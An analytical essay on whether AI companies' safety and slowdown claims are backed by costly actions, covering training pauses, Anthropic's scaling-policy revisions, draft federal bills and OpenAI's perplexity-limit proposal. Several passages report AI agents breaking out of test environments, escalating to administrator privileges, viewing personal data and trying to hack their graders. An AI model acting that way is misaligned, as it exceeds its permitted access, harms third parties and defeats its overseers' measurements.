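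Employees other than the co-founders also receive a special class of shares that gives them no money but lets them vote on certain limited matters. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing these employees and the founders together to overrule the company's trust, which may give employees more formal influence over Anthropic than workers have at most companies. Using that influence to slow development would work against the value of their own ordinary shares.

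### Telling the explanations apart

Three rival chief executives endorsed Amodei's call within hours, though their companies held different positions in the market. This is evidence against market position alone explaining the change. The evidence is slightly weaker because Musk is also a supplier to Anthropic, which Berkowitz notes is a major customer for his data centres. Either new evidence or the public outrage that week could have moved all four men at once, so their agreement does not help decide between those two explanations.

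OpenAI's internal discussions in August would show whether evidence or public pressure better explains its position on slowing down. Evidence is the better explanation if its executives were seriously planning to slow down before Coxon resigned and Congress took notice, while public pressure is more likely if pacing became urgent only in the second week of September. Records of those discussions may come out, as internal documents did in the tobacco cases, if the consumers' antitrust suit against the labs gets far enough for the court to order the companies to hand them over.

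If market position instead explains a company's enthusiasm for pacing, that enthusiasm should fall when its prospects improve. Mowshowitz expected Anthropic's growth to pick up again in the fourth quarter, yet Amodei went further in supporting pacing in November than in September, which is mild evidence against this explanation. A better test would come if Anthropic built a clear lead. It might then still support limits that constrained it the most, or it might start to prefer rules that preserved the companies' current ranking.

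Comparing what Anthropic tells different audiences about the same decision at the same time can show how much its message depends on the audience. If Amodei publishes another essay on the need to slow down, the company should explain in its next quarterly report what slowing will cost and why it accepts that cost. If the essay stresses sacrifice while the company promises uninterrupted progress in the report, the difference would be hard to attribute to new evidence.

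Amodei has also warned publicly that a swarm of agents could seize the internet between March and September 2027. He would not be refuted if no attack happened, because he was describing what such a swarm could do if developers failed to add safeguards. But evaluators inside the labs should be able to judge by then whether agents have the necessary abilities and still behave as they did in July. If they do not, and if evidence is what changed his mind before, he should be willing to say that the need to slow has become less urgent.

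## What companies did when caution had a price

A chief executive can adapt a statement to each audience, but a company that turns down a contract or holds back a model must accept the consequences. Such a decision is good evidence of concern for safety only if a company interested purely in profit would have decided differently. Most of AI companies' cautious decisions in 2026 also had some commercial benefit, which could at least partly explain them.

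### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Early in 2026, the US Defense Department wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* reports that the department responded by cutting its use of Claude and labelling Anthropic a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Atlas Daily writes that OpenAI's terms allowed a broad range of military uses, including surveillance of US citizens, although Altman said the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance.

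The $200 million contract that Anthropic lost was worth about four days of its first-quarter revenue. The label put much more revenue at risk, because companies that work for the Pentagon might have to stop using Claude too. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic still listed the dispute as a risk in October.

Outsiders could verify the refusal because the department punished it publicly. Anthropic kept refusing when it could have tried to end the dispute by accepting the terms, which is more informative than a single refusal would have been. A company that cared only about profit would probably not have risked a dispute with a government that could restrict its sales. The best commercial explanation is that a reputation for principle attracts customers and researchers, and that benefit may be real.

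The refusal is therefore strong evidence that Anthropic will risk money for some principles, but much weaker evidence that it would do so to slow development. The dispute was over how a customer could use Claude, and Anthropic could train its next model just as fast either way.

### Holding back Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers did. Anthropic said AI could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but it was unclear how much the model improved on finding them in practice.

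Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* offers two commercial reasons for the restriction. The first is that Anthropic was already short of computing power for its existing models, and users were complaining that Claude had become worse. Computers that served Mythos could not serve other customers. The problem would have been worst with subscribers, who pay a flat fee. Suppose a subscriber pays $200 a month and costs $100 to serve with an older model but $300 with Mythos. If that subscriber switched to Mythos, Anthropic's monthly profit of $100 would become a loss of $100.

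Stratechery's second reason is that the restriction hinders distillation. Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If only trusted organisations could use Mythos, competitors would find it harder to copy, and Anthropic could charge high prices for longer.

The restriction may have cost Anthropic little. Its revenue more than doubled in the quarter that began in April, which is consistent with Anthropic selling all the computing capacity it had. It could also open up access at any time, so it gave up nothing permanently. Outsiders could check who had access, but not how much spare capacity Anthropic had.

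Still, the shortage of computing power doesn't explain everything Anthropic did. A company that was only short of chips could have raised the price until demand fell to what it could supply, without choosing customers for their role in securing software. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public in June, it added safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's records could show whether it released Fable when the safeguards were ready or when new computers arrived.

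Stratechery compares Anthropic's alarming announcements to the boy who cried wolf, but notes that the wolf did come in the end. It also supports using Mythos to find and fix flaws, because even if this model is not a major threat, a later one will be. Safety and commerce both favoured restricting Mythos, so the decision is modest evidence that Anthropic would hold back a model when only safety favoured it.

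### Halts after the summer's break-ins

OpenAI halted some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Anthropic then became the second leading lab to reveal such a pause, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

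It is hard to tell how much either company stopped. Radar Digital's *Anthropic files for IPO and discloses delay in AI training* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors that four of its models had reached outside computer systems during security tests. A setup mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the unauthorised sessions lasted 10 to 34 hours. One model found a stored password, gained administrator privileges and looked at someone's personal data.

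Afterwards Anthropic suspended certain security tests and paused the riskiest reinforcement learning environments, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. If this was the pause Nolan describes, the phrase "training of unreleased models" makes it sound broader than it was. Other kinds of training may have continued.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, so the halt did not delay its next product for long. The halt's cost would depend on how many computers stood idle, which outsiders could not see. They also had only OpenAI's word that it had stopped training, and OpenAI could resume whenever it chose.

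A company with no concern for humanity would also have had good reasons to stop. An agent that attacks other companies exposes its developer to lawsuits. OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the system that graded them, and a model that earns rewards by cheating learns to cheat, which wastes expensive computing time. If an observer starts out thinking there is a 30% chance that a company is willing to slow down for safety, and 90% of willing companies and 75% of the others would halt after such an incident, the halt should raise that estimate to only about 34%. Stopping before anything has gone wrong is better evidence that a company is willing to slow down for safety.

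### OpenAI's decision not to list its shares

OpenAI chose not to list its shares in 2026, while Anthropic raised $81 billion by listing in November. OpenAI may have missed a chance to raise a similar sum, but it can still list later, and a listing would be public. A private company does not have to publish quarterly accounts or watch investors react to every announcement, so a company that was serious about pacing may find it easier to justify a delay if it stayed private.

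The decision has a simpler commercial explanation, though. In December, a Fortune headline described OpenAI's revenue growth rate as "reportedly stagnating", and a company gets a better price for its shares when growth looks strong. OpenAI also spent far more than it earned in 2025, and a prospectus would have let investors compare its figures with Anthropic's much better ones. The decision is therefore poor evidence about safety. It also leaves outsiders knowing less about what slowing down would cost OpenAI than about what it would cost Anthropic.

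### Anthropic's delayed pretraining run

The clearest test of a company's willingness to slow down alone came on 30 November 2026, when Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company had decided that the next generation required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to the passage StanislavKrym quotes. Amodei said that neither an incident nor any credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

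#### What stopped and what continued

The delay applied to one large training run. Anthropic kept selling its existing models, as Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Smaller-scale research also continued, and Amodei wrote that it would make up "some (but far from all) of the delay", in a footnote that Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes from TechCrunch. During the delay, Anthropic planned to fix vulnerabilities, set up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, replace outside software with its own, and clean its training data and reinforcement learning environments.

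*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had also already transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with no end date. It was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The transfers may cost Anthropic more than a six-week delay would, because experienced researchers are scarce and the transfers could last much longer. But some of the work will also make Claude more reliable, which customers pay for.

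Lotz reports that Amodei's list of voluntary steps also included pausing model launches. A launch pause affects sales sooner than a pretraining delay does, because customers could already be paying for a finished model. But a company short of computing power can also save money by holding back an expensive model, as may have happened with Mythos Preview.

#### How much time the delay buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks the project's model slightly underestimates the effect, but even doubling the estimate would give less than a week.

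Amodei's description and the forecasters' estimate are compatible because the first is about a company's lead over its rivals and the second is about when dangerous AI arrives. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, a six-week delay could use up half its lead. But its researchers keep finding better methods during those six weeks, and the eventual training run can use them, so the arrival of dangerous AI is delayed by much less than six weeks. The delay could therefore signal caution by giving up much of Anthropic's lead, but do little to slow the technology.

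Anthropic's other new rule may do more. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. The wait recurs with every such model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Amodei proposed a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days, for a future law. Lifland gives these median estimates of how much each would delay two milestones:

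| Waiting period, kept up throughout | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5–5 months later |

These estimates are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has promised only to try the 14-day wait. It could drop the experiment once each new model was speeding up research more than the last, when waiting would set its research back the most.

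#### Was it a real pause?

Several readers of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had given up anything. The commenter Archimedes suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the next weeks on later training stages anyway. This is possible, since Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Another commenter was suspicious because the delay would end around the time a new Congress took its seats.

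Others replied that a fake pause would be a foolish risk. Jacob Young expected that an employee would expose it. Afterimage thought that Anthropic would not throw away people's trust for such a small gain, unless superintelligence was only months away. RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff transfers and security work as further burdens, and noted that safety problems had slowed OpenAI by about as much that autumn.

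The replies make an outright lie unlikely, but they do less to rule out that Anthropic described a normal schedule in a flattering way. If Anthropic had planned to start in November but would probably have been late anyway, an employee would have little to expose. Outsiders could settle the matter by examining the training plans and computing reservations from before the decision. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with the outside evaluators it promised in September, and they may be able to check these records. They could also check whether the "smaller-scale" research expanded to use the computers that the large run left free.

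#### What investors already knew

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in pretraining a frontier model, intended to make the model's weights harder to steal. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic did not identify the model or say when the delay took place. It may have been the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, since the length and main purpose are similar. If so, Anthropic had told people who bought its shares about the delay, and the announcement contained less news than it seemed to. If the prospectus referred to an earlier model, Anthropic has delayed pretraining for security twice.

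The prospectus also suggests a commercial motive. It lists protecting Anthropic's intellectual property and preventing theft as reasons for the delay. A rival with stolen weights could run the model without paying to train it, so even a company that cared only about profit would want strong security. Such a company might still not have delayed training to get it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress against competitors and affect its revenue.

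Anthropic also needed to repair its reputation with people who worry about AI. Nolan reports that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day it listed its shares, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had just declared that it was not a safe lab. Anthropic uses its concern for safety to recruit researchers, so it could lose a lot if they stopped believing in that concern. But this pressure worked only because Anthropic had made safety part of its identity. It hopes a race to the top will work on other labs in the same way.

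#### How the shares moved

Anthropic's shares had fallen below their $83 offer price on 24 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). On 30 November, after the announcement, they opened about 7% higher. The company was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, so a rise of that size would add roughly $100 billion, far more than any plausible direct cost of a six-week delay.

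Investors may have decided that the delay made a disaster or a government crackdown less likely, or they may have been reacting to something else. Nolan writes that rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had made a major breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Anthropic did not confirm them, and some experts thought they were exaggerated, but such a rumour could raise a company's share price while alarming everyone else. One morning's trading is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

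If investors do reward short delays, future ones will be weaker evidence of sincerity, because insincere companies will copy them. This first delay is still some evidence, since Anthropic had to decide without knowing how investors would react. Its shares had begun trading less than two weeks before the announcement.

The delay is stronger evidence than a speech, but much weaker than a long delay with idle computers and an outside witness would be. Anthropic acted without waiting for its rivals, moved staff who could have been improving its products, and accepted some risk of falling behind. But it also kept selling, kept researching, protected its own property, and chose a delay short enough that it would do the company little harm.

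### How Anthropic loosened its promise to stop

In 2023, Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy that committed it to delaying any dangerous model. It was the first well-known safety framework, meaning a company's published policy on which dangers call for which safeguards, or for a halt. Anthropic has since given its rivals' behaviour a larger role in the policy.

| Version | What Anthropic promised | When rivals' behaviour could change that |
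|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | To "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safety procedures fell behind | In an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent |
| October 2024 | To have the required safeguards in place once a model reached a dangerous level of capability | If another developer reached such a level without equivalent safeguards and Anthropic would add little to the danger |
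| February 2026 | To "delay AI development and deployment as needed" while it is well ahead | Whenever it no longer has a significant lead |

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The argument is reasonable and matches the theory of races, in which slowing alone helps least when rivals are close behind. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it made the stronger promise. By 2026 the company was much closer to the point where the promise would apply, and keeping it would have cost far more.

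The revision shows how little the promise constrained Anthropic. Critics complained, but customers and investors did not leave in large numbers, and revenue kept growing fast. The promise may still have been sincere, since people can mean a promise when they make it and later decide that keeping it would require giving up too much.

The new version of the policy can still constrain Anthropic. Rijo reports that the company told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" the policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safeguards. Anthropic could therefore have delayed training partly to prepare to comply. If so, the policy influenced the company's decision, and the delay was less voluntary than Amodei suggested.

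The condition about having a lead leaves much to Anthropic's judgement. Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic could often decide that its lead is too small to count. It could also decide, in a case that mattered, that it was far enough ahead to wait. An outsider could test the condition by asking Anthropic to say in advance how many months count as a significant lead and who will measure it.

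### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, when it revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may now relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the relaxed requirements publicly, to check that they would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards stricter than the other developer's.

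Clauses like this can be reasonable. If a rival has already given criminals a tool, keeping a similar one from ordinary customers may protect nobody. The possibility that a company will relax its safeguards could also discourage rivals from cutting theirs, much as the threat of renewed racing keeps firms to a safe pace in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

One careless company can release all the others from their promises. Suppose five labs each have an independent 10% chance of dropping an important safeguard in a given year. The chance that at least one does so is about 41%. If the others then relax theirs, each lab's chance of weakening its safeguard rises from 10% to about 41%. OpenAI's condition that it stay stricter than the offender limits the damage, but a company slightly stricter than a very reckless rival can still be dangerous.

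OpenAI promised in its 2018 Charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It expected to work out the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

Keeping this promise would cost OpenAI most of its business, so the promise would be an extremely strong signal if OpenAI could not easily avoid keeping it. But OpenAI decides whether a rival is safety-conscious, close enough and ahead, so the promise reveals little about what OpenAI will do. Anthropic is an obvious candidate, since Amodei thinks that AI may soon be able to build its own successor. OpenAI has continued to compete with Anthropic, but it has not clearly broken its word, because it can say that Anthropic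 doesn't meet the description or that OpenAI is just as close.

### Scoring companies against the same commitments

A fairer way to judge promises is to check every company that made the same commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues did in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). They studied 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the US government from 2023 onwards, such as testing models before release, reporting on their capabilities and limits, and protecting unreleased weights from theft. They turned the commitments into a detailed scoring guide and gave each company points for what it had publicly disclosed.

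OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

These scores measure what companies disclosed publicly, which may differ from what they did. A company that guarded its weights well but said nothing about it, perhaps to avoid helping thieves, would have scored zero on weight security. A company with a large communications department might score well without being much safer. The commitments also didn't include slowing down, so OpenAI's high score is weak evidence that it would keep a promise to do so.

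The result on model weights is nevertheless worrying. In 2023 companies told the government they would invest in protecting their weights, but two years later most had published nothing that would let outsiders check whether they had. In late 2026 Anthropic still thought its own protection was inadequate for its next model.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode published a list of nine things that made it hard to reconcile Anthropic's actions with its warnings. Amodei replied at length, and Mowshowitz reproduces the exchange.

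| What Calvin listed | How Amodei responded |
|---|---|
| A team to design its own chips; computing deals worth $500 billion; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending of computing on faster AI research | These are ordinary business and came before the call for pacing |
| The weaker Responsible Scaling Policy; a separate compliance framework with no binding rules on using models inside the company | Anthropic needed the flexibility |
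| A letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins were best understood as the result of a misconfigured test; the remark "you can't do safety from second place"; a draft bill overriding parts of state law | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei answered with a list of choices from the same year that he said were costly to Anthropic and good for safety. The list included supporting SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and filtering requests about biology very aggressively. It also included holding back Mythos, the dispute with the Pentagon, supporting limits on chip exports, refusing to sell to companies based in China, publishing detailed risk reports and the essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, and giving 5% of Anthropic's stock to a public benefit fund. He thought this list far outweighed Calvin's.

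Mowshowitz agrees that these choices were costly and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks that in several cases other considerations, some of them not visible to the public, forced Anthropic to choose as it did. In his response to the November essay, he concludes that the company sometimes, but not always, does the right thing at a near-term cost.

The items on each list vary widely in what they show. Calvin's first four make Anthropic look like it is racing, which Amodei has never denied. The weaker scaling policy is a more serious criticism, because it changed what Anthropic had promised to do in exactly the situation Amodei now warns about. The letter to Congress also matters, because if Anthropic played down an incident when the truth was embarrassing, legislators should be more careful about relying on its account of the next one, even though it later retracted the claim.

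Amodei's list has the same problem. At the first day's closing price, 5% of Anthropic's stock would be worth about $87 billion, which probably makes the gift the most expensive item. But a company can give away shares and still train models as fast as before. Refusing Chinese customers loses Anthropic sales, but it also makes distillation harder, and limits on chip exports hold back its Chinese competitors. The aggressive biology filters are better evidence because they annoy paying customers every day and bring in no obvious revenue. However, they also protect Anthropic from the enormous liability that would follow an attack.

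Neither list can show how Anthropic usually behaves. Two companies might each face 100 decisions a year in which safety conflicts with profit, with one choosing safety 80 times and the other 20. A supporter could pick nine admirable decisions from either record, and a critic could pick nine bad ones. The lists would look much the same for both companies, even though one chose safety four times as often.

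Examples can still disprove sweeping claims. The Pentagon dispute makes it hard to believe that Anthropic's principles are only marketing, and the 2026 revision of its scaling policy is strong evidence that it doesn't keep its safety promises whatever they cost. A researcher who wanted to estimate how often a lab chooses caution would have to decide which decisions to count before knowing how they turned out. For example, the researcher could take every frontier model that each lab trained in a given year and record whether the lab delayed it, for how long, what the delay cost and whether an outsider confirmed the delay.

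## Which rules the companies ask for, and whom they would cost

A company that says AI development should slow down can also support a law that would require it to slow down. A bill specifies who must do what, so outsiders can work out which companies it would burden. A company's position on a bill is therefore more informative than its essays about the pace of development, especially if it expected that position to stay private.

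### State laws and election money

California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules should come from the federal government. Musk supported it, although it would have covered xAI. Anthropic asked for changes, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Amodei later said he had "mixed feelings", because an early law could make companies put most of their effort into requirements that matter little. Newsom vetoed the bill.

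SB 53, which California passed in 2025, requires less. Large developers must publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it, and in a reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says the company argued for a stronger version. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European agreements instead. Meta called the law a positive step after Newsom signed it. Anthropic also backed New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. OpenAI supported the final RAISE Act while asking for a national standard. None of these laws limits the speed of development, so a company can support them all without being willing to slow down.

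The companies differed more over federal laws that would override state ones. In March 2025 OpenAI and Google asked the White House for national rules to replace state ones. Meta was reportedly among the companies lobbying for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate rejected that July by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban.

Meta reported spending about $26 million on federal lobbying in 2025, on many subjects besides AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. Much more money went into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee that opposes separate AI rules in each state, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its donors include OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, and its first target was Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Meta put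 tens of millions of dollars into its own committees. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

Meta's spending matches what Zuckerberg says about slowing. Brockman's spending is harder to reconcile with the essay he co-signed in November 2026 in favour of limits on superintelligence, because he helped pay for a campaign against the author of one of the few AI safety laws in the country. The money was his own, though, not OpenAI's, and someone can sincerely want one national rule instead of fifty state ones. Anthropic's gift equalled about half a day of its revenue at the time, so the main harm to the company was the political enemies it made.

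### The bill Anthropic showed to Congress

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. After an incident like the Hugging Face break-in, officials could block a model only by showing that far worse harm was imminent.

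The draft was weaker than what Amodei had asked for in June. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared frontier models to airplanes and said the government should be able to block unsafe models. Under his proposal, the testers could be a government agency or private groups that the government authorised and inspected. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft let evaluators certify themselves. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that labs could pay their evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

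Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how much a block would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", pointed out that it did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

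Congress was already considering a stronger bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would set standards for evaluators. Both bills would override three state laws that Anthropic had helped to pass: SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. But the draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. Only Congress could tighten the rules, although Anthropic's Jack Clark thinks full recursive self-improvement might arrive next year. However, Hashim says the draft has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated research.

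Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, defended the draft in a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Cimino said the damage thresholds came from California law, and that a court should be able to act fast in an emergency but also guard against abuse of the power to block a model. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse, because in June the Commerce Department had used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

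Mowshowitz replied that a mistake with frontier AI may be impossible to undo, so the government should block first and argue in court afterwards. This seems right for the worst dangers, because a company that wins its case after a month has lost a month of sales, but it may be impossible to regain control of a model that has escaped. A quick hearing after the block would protect a company from arbitrary officials, at much less risk to everyone else than a hearing before it.

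The draft would have protected Anthropic, OpenAI and Google equally from the government. It is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic wanted to limit what regulators could do to frontier labs, but poor evidence that it wanted to burden its rivals. The federal tobacco law gave Philip Morris similar protection.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Cimino admitted the wording on state laws was "not precise enough", and that Anthropic promised to revise it, though only after the leak. Cimino also said that the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new to be in the draft. That explains why the draft did not include pacing, but not why its rules for evaluators were weaker than those in Amodei's June essay.

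### Amodei's five principles

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators like those Anthropic promised to accept in September. The law would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and would pace frontier development more generally. Amodei wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quoted, that any federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and that states should be free to go further in most areas.

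Rules requiring assessments, tests and evaluators would cost Anthropic little, because it already does much of what they require. A competitor starting from nothing would pay more. Developers of open-weight models would find it hardest to comply with a rule requiring dangerous models to be withdrawn. Anthropic can switch Claude off for its customers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

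The speed limit, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a lab uses a new model for research, would probably slow Anthropic more than most of its competitors. Suppose a new model would speed up research by 30% at a highly automated lab and by 10% at a less automated one. During a 75-day wait, the first lab would lose about 22 days of research at its old speed, and the second 7 or 8. Anthropic's business plan depends on automated research, so it is asking for a limit on something it values highly. OpenAI may be just as automated, in which case the two would lose about the same amount.

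An American limit on the speed of AI development would not apply to Chinese labs, which would gain time to catch up. Amodei wants to hold them back with export controls, and supports three bills on chips: MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Those bills would do Anthropic almost no harm, but they would harm Chinese labs a great deal and reduce American chipmakers' sales. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls, even though they hold back its Chinese competitors too.

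### OpenAI's limit on perplexity

OpenAI wants labs to agree on capability limits that rise over time, and suggests perplexity as the measure. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. For example, a model that always gives the correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Better models give the correct word a higher probability and so have lower perplexity, which means a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity for every lab's models.

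In November, Pachocki proposed limits on AI models, each of which labs would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor their models well enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Constantin reports that Altman and Brockman, who call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. They argue that shared rules would keep cautious labs from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's own halt in September came "at a real competitive cost".

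Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and agreed that loss is an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss misses what a model learns later through reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability, largely because of reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would have treated the two models the same.

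Kaplan also warned that such a limit would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that labs could use the wait to find better training methods. Cigarette companies similarly found ways around the 1971 advertising ban.

Kaplan thinks the measure is easy to game as well. A lab could, for instance, report its model's perplexity on text that the model predicts badly. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) reports that the company calculated its published figures on its own code. Outsiders therefore cannot repeat the test. An independent evaluator could reduce the problem by testing every lab's model on the same secret text.

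Each company may prefer the measure that suits it. A limit on loss would do little to restrict a lab that gets most of its advantage from reinforcement learning, but a lab with unusually good pretraining would reach it first. That could explain why OpenAI proposed this measure and Anthropic objected, but confirming it would require comparing both labs' models on the same text. Kaplan's main objection is sound either way, since OpenAI's own models illustrate it.

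Labs that are behind would gain from a limit on loss, because they could keep training until they reached it. Open-weight developers would also gain at first, but they might then be unable to go further, because a developer cannot monitor how people use a model after publishing its weights. Chinese labs would lose nothing unless China joined. OpenAI describes the most capable systems as increasingly vital to countries, which suggests that China would be hard to persuade to accept a limit.

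| Rule | Leading American labs | Labs that are behind | Open-weight developers | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests, audits and evaluators | Low cost, since they do much of this already | Higher cost relative to revenue | High cost if they must be able to withdraw a model | None, unless they sell in the US |
| 60–90 day wait before research use | High cost if their research is highly automated | Lower cost | Lower cost | None, and they gain time |
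| Limit on perplexity | They reach it first | None until they catch up | None at first, but perhaps a permanent ceiling later | None without an agreement |
| Chip export controls | None | None | None for American ones | High cost |

### The charge of regulatory capture

Dave Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, argued against Amodei's September plan within a week, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). He accepts that Amodei believes what he writes, so his argument doesn't depend on showing that anyone lied. Karpf calls the plan "a series of proposals that all benefit Anthropic", and expects the company to revise them whenever they hinder it. Under the plan, the government would require every lab to adopt testing and auditing practices that Anthropic already has, and the industry would largely supervise itself.

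Karpf's most detailed objection is to embedded evaluators. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government requires banks to accept supervisors and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would sit beside junior employees who earn about $400,000 a year. If the evaluator earned $80,000, the obvious next step would be a job at Anthropic, which is a reason not to annoy the company. If the evaluator earned as much as the employees, the money would probably come from Anthropic's investors. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

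Karpf also cites the writer SE Gyges, who argues that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, is "not meaningfully independent", has too few staff, and has no power over Anthropic that the company couldn't take away.

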